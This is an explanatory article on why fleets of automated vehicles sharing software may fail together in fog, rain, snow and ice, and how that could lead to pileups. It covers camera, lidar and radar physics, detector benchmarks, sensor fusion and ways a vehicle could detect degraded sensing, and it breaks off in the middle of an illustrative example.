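# Correlated perception failures of automated vehicles in severe weather, and the risk of large pileups

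## What is a correlated perception failure in a fleet of automated vehicles?

Perception failures in a fleet of automated vehicles are correlated when several vehicles misread a scene at about the same time more often than they would if each failed independently. Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into an estimate of the road, the objects on it and their motion. Severe weather can trigger correlated failures because a storm affects many vehicles at once, and vehicles from one operator largely share their software and sensors. Safety engineers worry most about pileups, which are chains of collisions in which arriving vehicles hit those that have already crashed or stopped.

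Suppose twenty automated vehicles running the same software are due to reach a fog bank on a freeway within ten minutes, and a truck has stopped inside the fog. If the first vehicle's perception system misses the truck, the second vehicle's probably will too. For illustration, assume each vehicle has a one in a hundred chance of missing it. If failures were independent, no vehicle would miss the truck in most such fog banks, and one would in a few. If every failure came from one shared defect, all twenty vehicles would miss the truck in one fog bank out of a hundred, and none would in the other ninety-nine. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of this risk.

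Twenty human drivers would differ more than twenty copies of one program. Some are more cautious than others, some are in a hurry, and some know where fog settles on the route. Their tyres and brakes differ too. But human drivers aren't independent either, because many of them drive too fast for the visibility, follow the tail lights in front and slow down only when the car ahead does. Fog pileups were happening long before cars were automated. Variety doesn't always protect people, since a pileup can begin when one driver brakes hard and the driver behind doesn't. Twenty copies of one program could do much worse than twenty people if the program handles fog badly, and much better if it slows every vehicle to a speed that suits the visibility.

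### From sensor to brake

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a chain that starts with sensors. These are cameras, radar and, on many robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception turns their raw signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where the objects will go next, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

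Weather can cause a failure at any stage of automated driving, from sensing to control. Fog scatters laser light and washes out camera images, so the sensor data are poor before perception begins. Even with usable data, the perception system may classify spray as a solid object or discard a real car as spray. The prediction system may forecast that the truck ahead will keep moving when traffic beyond the edge of visibility has stopped. The planning system may set a speed suited to clear weather. On ice, the control system may command a stop that the tyres cannot deliver.

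Strictly speaking, only a failure in the first two links is a perception failure. In practice the links are hard to separate, even for the company that built them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave an example involving roadworks rather than weather in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, 2026. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception error and the second a planning error, and Waymo's remedy changed both perception and planning.

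In some newer designs, called end-to-end, a trained model turns sensor input into driving output without separate hand-built stages. Tesla uses such a model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). With these designs, an investigator may never find a point at which perception ended and planning began.

### What happens when the system cannot cope

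Two kinds of product use this technology, and they fail differently. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and take over when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known example. An automated driving system, or ADS, does all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver supervising. Waymo's robotaxis use an ADS.

When driver assistance fails, the person in the driver's seat has to take over. That person may have stopped paying attention after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, and must see through the same fog that blinded the cameras. Human supervision still makes failures across the fleet somewhat less correlated, because drivers don't all look away at the same moment. How much it helps depends on how well people supervise a system that rarely requires them to intervene.

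When an ADS fails, there is no driver in the seat to take over. The vehicle's fallback is a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Ideally it stops on a shoulder or in a side street, but sometimes it stops in its lane. That is a nuisance on a quiet city street, but on a foggy freeway the next driver may hit the stopped car. Any fallback also depends on the problem being detected. If the system wrongly computes that the lane ahead is empty, nothing triggers a stop or an alert.

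Tesla's driverless taxis and its customers' supervised cars can share faults. Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the software on the company's two robotaxi models as the same, and that Tesla planned to give that software to ordinary customers with version 15. If so, both the taxis and the private cars could have the same weakness in fog. When the software failed, a taxi would fall back on stopping in the road, while a private car would rely on an owner who might be distracted.

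Operators try to keep an ADS out of conditions it cannot handle by setting an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they approve it to drive. An ODD can exclude weather as common as rain. Before its January 2026 software release, the driverless-truck company Aurora was still validating driverless running in rain and heavy wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Waymo opened service in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing in snow and winter driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. An ODD limit works only if the operator or the vehicle detects in time that conditions are reaching it. A dispatcher can hold trucks back when rain is forecast, but a patch of valley fog before dawn comes with much less warning.

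Operators also employ remote assistance staff, who respond to a vehicle's requests for help or suggest a path, usually without driving it directly. According to NHTSA's recall file, Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone defect included more remote assistance. This suits a single stranded car, but twenty cars stranded in one fog bank would send twenty requests to the same staff within minutes, and there may be too few staff to help them all at once.

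### Exposure, weakness and response

Shared exposure, shared weakness and shared response have different causes and different fixes, but people who discuss fleet-wide failure often don't distinguish between them.

Shared exposure means that many vehicles are in the same storm. It doesn't require common software; human drivers share exposure every time it snows. The number of vehicles exposed depends on how densely an operator deploys them. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed a Bloomberg breakdown with more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles across more than 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, and more than 900 across more than 310 square kilometres in Los Angeles. That is very roughly 14 vehicles per ten square kilometres around San Francisco and 29 in Los Angeles, if all of them were out and evenly spread. They never quite are, but it is still reasonable to assume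 that twenty vehicles could be under one cloud.

Shared weakness means that vehicles make the same error on the same input. The seven Waymos among the cones illustrate this. So does Waymo's estimate in the recall form that 100 percent of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a fault in software that all of them ran. However, NHTSA's file gives only the number of vehicles that entered the closed lanes, not the number that met similar cones that day and drove past correctly. Seven failures would suggest near-perfect correlation if only those seven vehicles met such cones, but a weaker one if several hundred did. The same data will be missing for storms, because news reports will cover the stalled vehicles while the rest of the fleet goes uncounted.

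Vehicles described as running the "same software" can also differ in hardware. Waymo's Texas fleet had 874 Jaguar I-Paces and 447 of the newer Ojai in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times described the Ojai as built to perform better in adverse conditions. Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, according to Elon Musk. Such differences can prevent a weakness from affecting every vehicle, but they are not a reliable safeguard, because two generations of vehicle may have different cameras and still use software with the same mistaken assumption about fog.

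Shared response means that the vehicles all do the same thing, such as stop or slow down, whether or not anything has failed. Both cases occurred in San Francisco in November 2026. Several Waymo taxis stalled in the streets during heavy rain, and Waymo halted service for a day. With more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, it then suspended its Bay Area service in advance, at 4 a.m. on the Monday, after discussions with the city. Such a fleet pause, in which an operator takes all its vehicles in an area off the road, produces about the most strongly correlated behaviour possible. It is safe because the vehicles are off the road before the water rises, whereas the result is far worse if a fleet responds just as uniformly by stopping in live traffic lanes.

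Correlated perception failures can cause a pileup only if vehicles are moving fast, sight distance is short, and traffic keeps arriving from behind. Vehicles at walking pace can usually stop, but at higher speeds in poor visibility, a driver or sensor may detect an obstacle too late. Twenty robotaxis that stall on flooded city streets may block an ambulance, which is serious, but speeds there are too low for a chain of heavy collisions. A single car stopped in a fogbound freeway lane can start a pileup without any correlated failure. Correlation adds the risk that several vehicles become obstacles at once, or that several following vehicles fail to brake for the same obstacle. At present, most of the following vehicles would have human drivers.

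### How many vehicles, and on which roads

By the end of 2026, robotaxi fleets had grown to thousands of cars. Waymo ran roughly 4,000 in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, however, so the number of vehicles in a storm would overstate the number of people inside them.

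On November 17, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, and Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati noted that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres between July and September, according to the company's third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026).

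Far more vehicles have driver assistance than can drive themselves. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, including upfront purchases but not free trials. That is over 400 times the size of Waymo's fleet, and other carmakers sell driver assistance too. Drivers using FSD in those Teslas are supposed to stay attentive at the wheel.

The number of driverless trucks is tiny by comparison. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 10 trucks in driverless operation in December 2025, before the company shrank the fleet to free trucks for route validation. A year later, Aurora had a little over 20 trucks built or in the fleet and planned 20 more a week from early December, according to the German investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). That page is a weak source, and production plans in this industry tend to slip. Fisher's *Inside Kodiak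 AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) reports that Kodiak, another truck developer, was still approaching its first driverless highway runs as of December 1.

For pileups, the number of vehicles on freeways matters more than any of these totals. The Waymo recall covered the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, which is close to the whole fleet. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin until November, then suspended them everywhere after California barred its cars from state freeways. Aurora has few trucks, but they are used for long-distance highway driving, including a route of more than 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The Texas register does not show where Tesla's robotaxis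 drive. Supervised vehicles were therefore almost certainly the largest group that could carry the same software weakness into freeway fog in December 2026. The driverless share was small, and its freeway use depended mostly on getting permission or new trucks.

### What the weather-crash figures show

About 21 percent of crashes and about 16 percent of road deaths in the United States happened in adverse weather or on slick pavement, according to the Federal Highway Administration's widely used but old averages for 2007 to 2016. Wet roads and rain account for most of these. The figures include crashes on roads still wet from earlier rain, even under a clear sky, so a count of only those that happened during rain, snow or fog would be lower.

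The 21 percent share shows that weather-related crashes are common, so a safety argument that covers only dry roads omits many crashes. It doesn't show that weather caused them, since some would have happened anyway. Calculating risk per mile would also require the share of driving done in such conditions. The lower share of deaths may reflect drivers slowing down and hitting things more gently, but the percentages aren't enough to establish that. The figures describe human drivers almost entirely. They also count a two-car collision in drizzle and a hundred-vehicle pileup in fog as one crash each, so the 21 percent doesn't measure how often failures cluster.

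## How do rain, snow, fog, glare and standing water degrade perception?

Bad weather puts water or ice between a sensor and the road, and often on the sensor itself. Cameras, lidar and radar work at different wavelengths, so the same weather affects them differently. Fog that limits a camera's view to 100 metres may barely affect the radar beside it, while wet snow can coat every sensor on the car. Engineers can calculate much of the signal loss at the sensor from ordinary optics, but predicting what a trained network will output from degraded input is harder.

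### Cameras: contrast, glare and dirty lenses

A camera can pick out a distant object only if the object contrasts with its background. Fog droplets scatter the object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so dark and bright things fade towards the same grey. Koschmieder's law describes the loss in daylight for an object seen against the horizon:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−σd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, C(d) is the contrast at distance d, and σ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, σ is roughly 3 divided by the visibility.

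In fog with 100 metres of visibility, σ is 0.03 per metre. A black truck keeps about 22 percent of its contrast at 50 metres, 5 percent at 100 metres and 1 percent at 150 metres. Because contrast falls exponentially with distance, a camera's range grows much more slowly than its sensitivity. A camera that could detect an object at 1 percent contrast instead of 5 would be five times as sensitive, but its range in this fog would grow only from 100 to about 154 metres.

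Glare is a problem of too much light rather than too little contrast. A low sun, oncoming headlights, or their reflection from a wet road can saturate part of the image and hide whatever is there, though the effect may last only seconds. Researchers test for glare less consistently than for fog or snow. ACDC, a widely used set of real driving images in bad weather, covers fog, rain, snow and night but has no glare category, whereas the dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has one for direct sunlight.

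Water on a camera lens obstructs the view for longer than water in the air. A falling snowflake hides a few pixels for one frame, but a drop or patch of ice on the lens stays in place and can hide the same stretch of lane for many frames. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists condensation and raindrops on the lens among the main environmental faults of cameras, along with glare and contrast loss in fog. A camera-only design such as Tesla's has no other type of sensor to detect what the cameras miss.

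### Lidar: weaker echoes and false points

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and low contrast matter little. However, its pulse has to cross the fog twice. For a target that fills the beam, a simplified range equation gives the power that returns to the detector:

P(R) = K · ρ · e^(−2σR) / R²

R is the distance, ρ is the share of light that the target reflects, and K represents the laser's power and the optics. The factor of 2 accounts for the light's trip out and back. σ includes both absorption by water and scattering by droplets. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of most automotive lasers, so σ is roughly the same for both.

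Suppose a lidar can detect a dark car up to 200 metres away in clear air. In the fog described above, the equation gives a range of about 48 metres, which a car at 65 miles per hour covers in 1.7 seconds. Ten times the laser power would extend the range only to about 72 metres.

Some of the scattered light also returns to the sensor. This backscatter is strongest from droplets close to the car, and a detector may register it instead of the fainter echo from a more distant vehicle. Snowflakes and spray also produce separate false points in the air. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) reports that falling snow accounted for 9 percent of the points in a frame on average, and 28 percent in the worst frame, in WADS-3D, a lidar dataset from snowstorms in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Software can filter these points out, but a filter that is too strict also deletes the sparse points from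 a real car.

### Radar: through the fog, but coarse

Automotive radar works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are usually a few hundredths of a millimetre across or less, too small to scatter these waves much, so radar passes through fog that is too thick for a camera. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain adds false echoes and weakens the signal, though far less than thick fog weakens light.

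The long wavelength also gives radar coarse angular resolution. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A 10-centimetre antenna resolves about 0.04 radians, or a little over two degrees, which spans about 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is wider than a typical freeway lane, so the radar may detect a stopped vehicle but not whether it is in the lane or on the shoulder. Larger antenna arrays and newer processing improve the resolution, but radar still gives much less detail than lidar.

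Radar has particular trouble detecting stopped vehicles. It measures how fast an object approaches from the shift in frequency of its echo, which makes a moving car stand out from the background. But when a car travels at 30 metres per second, a truck stopped ahead approaches it at the same speed as the guardrail, the sign gantry and the bridge. A filter that discards everything fixed to the ground prevents false alarms but also removes the truck. Some designers of older driver-assistance systems accepted this because braking for every bridge is also dangerous. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, which helps to separate a truck from the bridge above it. They can still detect what Possenti and colleagues call ghost targets, where a signal bounces off several surfaces and produces an echo that appears to come from an empty place.

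### Lane markings, spray, ice and standing water

Snow hides lane markings, and at night headlights reflecting off a film of water can make them almost invisible. A vehicle with a detailed map can work out where the lanes are by matching lidar points to buildings, barriers and poles, unless snowbanks have changed the roadside too much. But human drivers on a snowy freeway follow the wheel tracks of the cars ahead, and those tracks may straddle two painted lanes, so even a car that positions itself perfectly in the mapped lane may end up partly in someone else's path.

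Trucks on wet roads throw up spray. Unlike fog, the spray follows the truck at the speed of traffic, so software that tracks lidar points over several frames may mistake it for another vehicle. The spray can also hide the back of the truck from cameras and lidar just as the truck starts to brake. Radar mostly passes through the spray, although a film of dirty water on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

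Black ice is even harder to detect, because the danger comes from low friction, which none of these sensors measures. Tyres typically have a friction coefficient of around 0.7 on dry asphalt and around 0.1 on ice. Braking distance is inversely proportional to friction, so stopping from the same speed takes about seven times as far on ice. Black ice is thin and transparent, so to a camera it looks much like damp asphalt. Lidar beams hit the road ahead at a shallow angle, and both ice and water reflect most of the light away from the car, so the lidar gets a weak echo or none in either case.

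Air temperature helps distinguish water from ice, since ice is unlikely on a warm day, but the road surface can be several degrees warmer or colder than the air. Specialised infrared sensors can tell the two apart over short distances because water and ice absorb different wavelengths. A car can also measure friction by braking and comparing the speed of its wheels with its own speed. This works well for the road already under the tyres but gives little information about a bridge 200 metres ahead.

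The depth of standing water is also hard to measure. A camera records only the surface and its reflections, most lidar light reflects away from the sensor, and radar at 77 gigahertz penetrates less than about a millimetre of water. A puddle 10 centimetres deep and a flood 60 centimetres deep can give nearly the same readings, so the system has to infer depth from indirect evidence. For example, if a map shows that the lowest point of an underpass is 60 centimetres below the road at the water's edge, the water at that point is about 60 centimetres deep. This works only if the map's elevations are accurate, the system locates the water's edge correctly and the flood hasn't washed away the road underneath. Other clues are half-submerged kerbs and the wheels of cars ahead, which human drivers also use and misjudge.

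### How a trained network fails on unfamiliar input

Most perception software relies on neural networks trained to match labelled examples, and these networks work best on inputs that resemble those examples. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use distribution shift. Bad weather often causes it, because most driving data come from ordinary days. A person may slow down when a scene looks strange, but a standard detector processes a blurred image in the same way as a clear one and has no separate output to indicate that the image is unusual.

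A detector assigns each candidate object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, so it may miss a real truck if fog lowers the truck's score too far. Fog can also distort distance estimates. A network that estimates depth from a single camera image uses cues such as apparent size, position and texture, and haze tends to make things look farther away, so the network may overestimate the distance to a nearby truck. A detector may also give a high score to a car where there is only spray. The score reflects patterns in the training data, and it may no longer match the real chance of being right when the weather changes.

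These errors affect driving in different ways. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic signals, and in just over half of them altered the list of objects sent to the vehicle's control software. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in the reported positions reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. The simulations did not include weather, and the ranking would probably be different on a freeway. But a benchmark that counts only missed and false detections would overlook delays, which also raised the odds of a collision.

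### What tests on real bad weather found

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested distribution shift about as directly as public data allow. They trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on 3,134 real images from ACDC without further training. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half their combined area. The table gives the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

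| Condition | Car | Bus | Truck | Person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 68 |
| Fog | 83 | 69 | 66 | 57 | 69 |
| Rain | 78 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 52 |
| Snow | 84 | 26 | 39 | 58 | 52 |
| Night | 65 | 14 | 6 | 42 | 32 |

On average, the detector lost about a quarter of its accuracy in rain and snow and more than half at night. Fog seems harmless in this table largely because the average gives each class equal weight, even though the fog images contain only 23 buses. The bus score rose on those 23, which offset a real fall for people. The score of 6 for trucks at night is just as unreliable, since it is based on only 22 trucks. The clear-weather and bad-weather datasets also come from different places and different cameras, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with weather. That could explain why the score for buses fell so much more than the score for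 cars.

Mahin and colleagues also measured the average gap between each detector's confidence scores and the share of its detections that were correct. The three YOLO detectors kept that gap below 0.03 in every condition. For Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. For DETR, which uses a transformer, it rose from 0.44 to 0.55, but DETR's clear-weather accuracy was so low that the training setup may be at fault. The YOLO result is encouraging, but the measure leaves out any object that a model misses entirely, even a truck.

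Yang and Bos ran five lidar detectors on WADS-3D, which has 30,104 labelled cars, and on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset, and found that accuracy rose as snowfall got heavier. Falling snow did interfere with detection, since filtering it out improved accuracy on WADS-3D by an average of 6.72 percent, but the upward trend remained after filtering. The better explanation for the trend was that cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more laser points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow makes a car larger and covers shiny paint, which reflects a beam away, with a matt surface that scatters some of it back.

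This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the finding doesn't mean that lidar works better in a blizzard than on a clear day, because the study compared heavier snow with lighter snow. The heavy-snow frames may simply have contained cars that were easier to detect. Cars whose echoes were wiped out by snow may also never have been labeled, so missing them would not have lowered a detector's score. The study does show that "accuracy in snow" depends heavily on which cars are in the sample, so a single percentage for a weather category can make the weather look more or less harmful than it is.

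### From lost points to lost tracks

A detector that misses a car in one frame may find it again in the next, a fraction of a second later. Tracking software links detections over time to estimate speed and direction. It can bridge a short gap, but it can also turn a small error into a large one. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, studied this in a system with a lidar detector, a tracker and a module that predicts where vehicles will go. In one example, they removed 15 laser points from the front of a single car at a single moment. The detector's estimate of the car's heading was then wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction.

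For their main experiment, the researchers took 123 twenty-second scenes recorded in clear weather from the nuScenes dataset and added simulated rain, which removed some points, added errors to the measured distances of others and created false echoes. A search algorithm varied the rain from step to step to find the most likely sequence that would cause a failure. Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position. Prediction failed if all five of the system's most confident forecasts ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually went. They excluded vehicles on which the system already failed without rain.

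At rain rates of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the search produced a failure rate of 51.2 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for random sampling. At 5 to 15 millimetres per hour, the rates were 31.7 and 22.1 percent. These rates can't be applied to ordinary rainy driving, because the rain was simulated and the search was designed to find failures. The software is also several years old. The result is still relevant to storms because it shows that the order and timing of small losses can matter as much as their total, which an average over single frames would miss.

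### Simulated weather, research models and deployed systems

Researchers simulate weather because real examples are scarce and hard to label. According to *FogDrive* (2026), ACDC contains only about 1,000 foggy images, without matching lidar or radar data. DENSE, a dataset with several sensor types, drew on more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used 442 fog samples from DENSE to check a model trained on clear data and tested mainly on simulated weather. A few hundred samples can show that a method works outside the simulator, but they can't establish how it performs in the rare conditions that cause pileups.

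Simulated snow is a better proxy for real weather than simulated fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared how networks that label every pixel of a road scene scored on artificially altered images and on the real images in ACDC. The correlation across all conditions was 0.76, which the authors regard as good support for synthetic testing. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. One likely reason is that the fog in such tests is an image filter. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that fog in physical simulations depends on depth and illumination, while fog from simple filters does not.

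The high correlation for snow means that models which do well on artificial snow tend to do well on real snow, so the test is useful for choosing between models, even though the size of the loss may differ. Lidar simulations have their own gap because, as Yang and Bos point out, they mostly model snow in the air and leave out snow that has settled on cars and streets.

It is harder to judge how deployed systems compare with research models, because operators rarely publish detection scores by weather. Deployed systems have advantages that most of these experiments lack, such as more sensors, maps, training data from bad weather and sensor-cleaning devices. A robotaxi's losses would therefore probably be smaller than those Mahin and colleagues measured in the same rain. However, Waymo was still testing in snow when it opened in Denver, which suggests that it did not yet consider its evidence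 sufficient.

Research benchmarks can also be less demanding than freeway driving. One common test on K-Radar, a Korean dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings in real bad weather, scores only the detection of vehicles within 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 72 metres in about two and a half seconds, so a system could do well on this test and still detect a stopped truck too late.

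### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Its supporters argue that radar compensates for lidar's weakness in fog, lidar compensates for radar's low resolution, and cameras identify what both have detected. Suppose each sensor misses one stopped car in ten. If the misses were independent, all three sensors would miss one car in a thousand. If every miss came from slush covering all three at once, they would all miss one car in ten. The case for fusion therefore depends on whether the sensors fail at different times.

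In the K-Radar dataset's heavy snow, the three sensors fail in at least partly different ways. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained one network to run with any combination of them. The table gives the network's average precision for sedans, under a fairly lenient rule for how closely a predicted 3D box must match the real car.

| Sensors | Normal weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
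|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.9 | no score | no score |
| Radar | 40.7 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| All three | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

In normal weather, lidar was far better than radar, and adding radar helped only a little. In heavy snow, the two were about equal alone, but together they scored roughly ten points higher than either, which would be hard to explain if both missed the same cars. Radar can't really have improved in snow, so the snowy scenes must have contained cars that were easier for it to detect, and comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of weather. Comparing results within the heavy-snow column is safer, because every combination of sensors was tested on the same scenes. Those results support fusion, although the full set of sensors still scored 13 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather.

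The sensors do much worse together when the weather covers them. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the K-Radar recordings by the state of the camera image instead of by the type of weather. In 9 of the 58 recordings, snow, rain or fog had blocked the whole image. A camera failure alone should not have affected detectors that used only lidar and radar, but two of these did worse in the blocked recordings. The accuracy of one fell from 77.0 with clear images to 59.0 with blocked ones, and the other fell from 68.8 to 38.8. These scores rate a car's position and outline as seen from above, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The scenes also differed, which may explain part of the drop. Still, one would expect both detectors to do worse if the weather that blocked the camera also weakened the lidar and radar.

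In the blocked recordings, adding the camera in the usual way lowered the first detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6, because the useless image added noise. Park and colleagues then trained a network to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and suppress the rest, which brought the score back to 59.0. This also improved results when the image was only partly blocked. But when the whole image was lost, their method could at best ignore the camera, which left the vehicle with two weakened sensors instead of the usual three good ones.

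Sensors can also fail together because water, ice and dirt build up on them. Possenti and colleagues describe drops on camera lenses, mud and ice on lidar windows, and contamination on radar covers that weakens the signal. A car driving through slush can pick up all of these at once. Paek and Kong show a case in which snow on the lidar blocked its forward view while there were vehicles ahead. Good sensor placement can reduce this risk, as can heaters, wipers and air jets if they clear the sensors as fast as the storm covers them.

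Dense fog also makes sensor fusion harder, even when every sensor is clean. If a truck has stopped 120 metres ahead, beyond the range of the camera and lidar, the radar receives an echo from something stationary, which could be the truck, a sign or a bridge. In clear weather the other sensors would identify the object, but here they can't detect it. If the software acts on the radar alone, the vehicle will sometimes brake hard for a bridge on a freeway, with traffic close behind. If the software waits for confirmation, the vehicle may hit the truck. Driving more slowly gives the vehicle more time to identify the object, but the software will slow down only if it receives information that the range of its cameras and lidar is too short.

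## Can a vehicle tell that it no longer sees well enough?

A vehicle that detects when it can no longer see well enough can slow down, warn the driver or pull over. Otherwise, it enters the fog at the speed it was travelling on the clear road. Suppose a car can't detect a stopped truck until it is 50 metres away. The car would reach the truck in 3.7 seconds at 30 miles per hour, but in 1.7 seconds at 65, with nearly five times as much kinetic energy.

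An unnoticed loss triggers no fallback either, and the operator receives data that look like a normal trip.

Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect that its sensing has become too poor to rely on. This is hard because an empty lane and a lane with an undetected truck produce the same list of objects, so the software needs evidence beyond that list.

### Five sources of evidence

Dirt and ice stay in the same place on a lens while the scene moves past. Blockage checks therefore look for patches of the image that stay blurred or unchanged over many frames, or for a sector in which the lidar suddenly gets no echoes. They work best when only part of a sensor is covered, because the rest provides a comparison. Fog and an even film of condensation are harder to detect because they affect the whole view. A snowy parking lot can also make a clean camera appear blocked, because the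 image contains large white areas with little texture.

NHTSA found that Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car across a parking lot while its owner watches through a phone app, twice failed to detect snow partly or fully covering the forward cameras. Both cars hit parked vehicles. The app showed the blocked view, but neither user stopped the car. Tesla released two updates in January 2025 to improve blockage detection, partly to catch more cases of snow and condensation, according to *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*.

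Another approach is to compare sensors that work on different principles. If the radar tracks a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. This requires a second type of sensor but no model of fog. It fails if slush covers every sensor and they all show an empty road. Radar also picks up bridges and signs, so some mismatch with the camera is normal even on a clear day. A camera-only car can compare cameras with overlapping views, but the same sun or fog can affect them all.

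Out-of-distribution detection measures how unlike the training data an input is. One common method uses the network's features, the list of numbers into which it condenses an image. Engineers compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features over the training images, then score a new image x by its Mahalanobis distance D:

D(x)² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here f(x) is the new image's list of features. The covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images varied little. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input.

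However, an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. A truck with a giant face painted on the back may get a high score even though the detector finds it easily. Thin haze may get a low score even when it hides a distant car. Training on foggy images can make this check less useful, because fog then counts as familiar and the score falls, although a distant truck is no easier to see. Separately trained networks can also make the same mistake if they learned from the same images.

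A car can also try to measure visibility directly. The difference in brightness between a lane marking and the pavement shrinks exponentially with distance in fog, just as contrast does. If B₁ and B₂ are the differences that a camera records for similar markings at distances d₁ and d₂, then the extinction coefficient is:

σ = ln(B₁ / B₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

Suppose the difference at 50 metres is 41 percent of the difference at 20 metres. The logarithm is about 0.9, so σ is 0.9 divided by 30, or 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of about 100 metres. The planning software can use this distance to set a speed. But snow or wear can hide the markings, and the formula assumes evenly lit fog, while headlights at night light it unevenly. The method doesn't detect glare, and it measures only the air between the car and the markings, so the car may not detect a dense fog bank until it gets there.

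Weather stations, forecasts and roadside visibility sensors still work when there is slush on the car. Low sun is even easier to predict, since software can calculate the sun's direction and compare it with the car's heading. But a station may report clear air while fog fills the next valley, and the sun's position doesn't indicate whether a cloud is in front of it. Outside data are therefore more useful for applying an operator's weather limits before a trip than for deciding when to brake.

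These methods have different weak points, which is a good reason to combine them. Someone still has to choose how much combined evidence is enough for the car to act.

### Missed fog and false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet drives a million minutes on freeways, and in 1,000 of them a car's sensing is too poor to rely on. The software gives every minute a degradation score. Scores in good minutes follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. In degraded minutes, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 15. A car slows down or warns its driver whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

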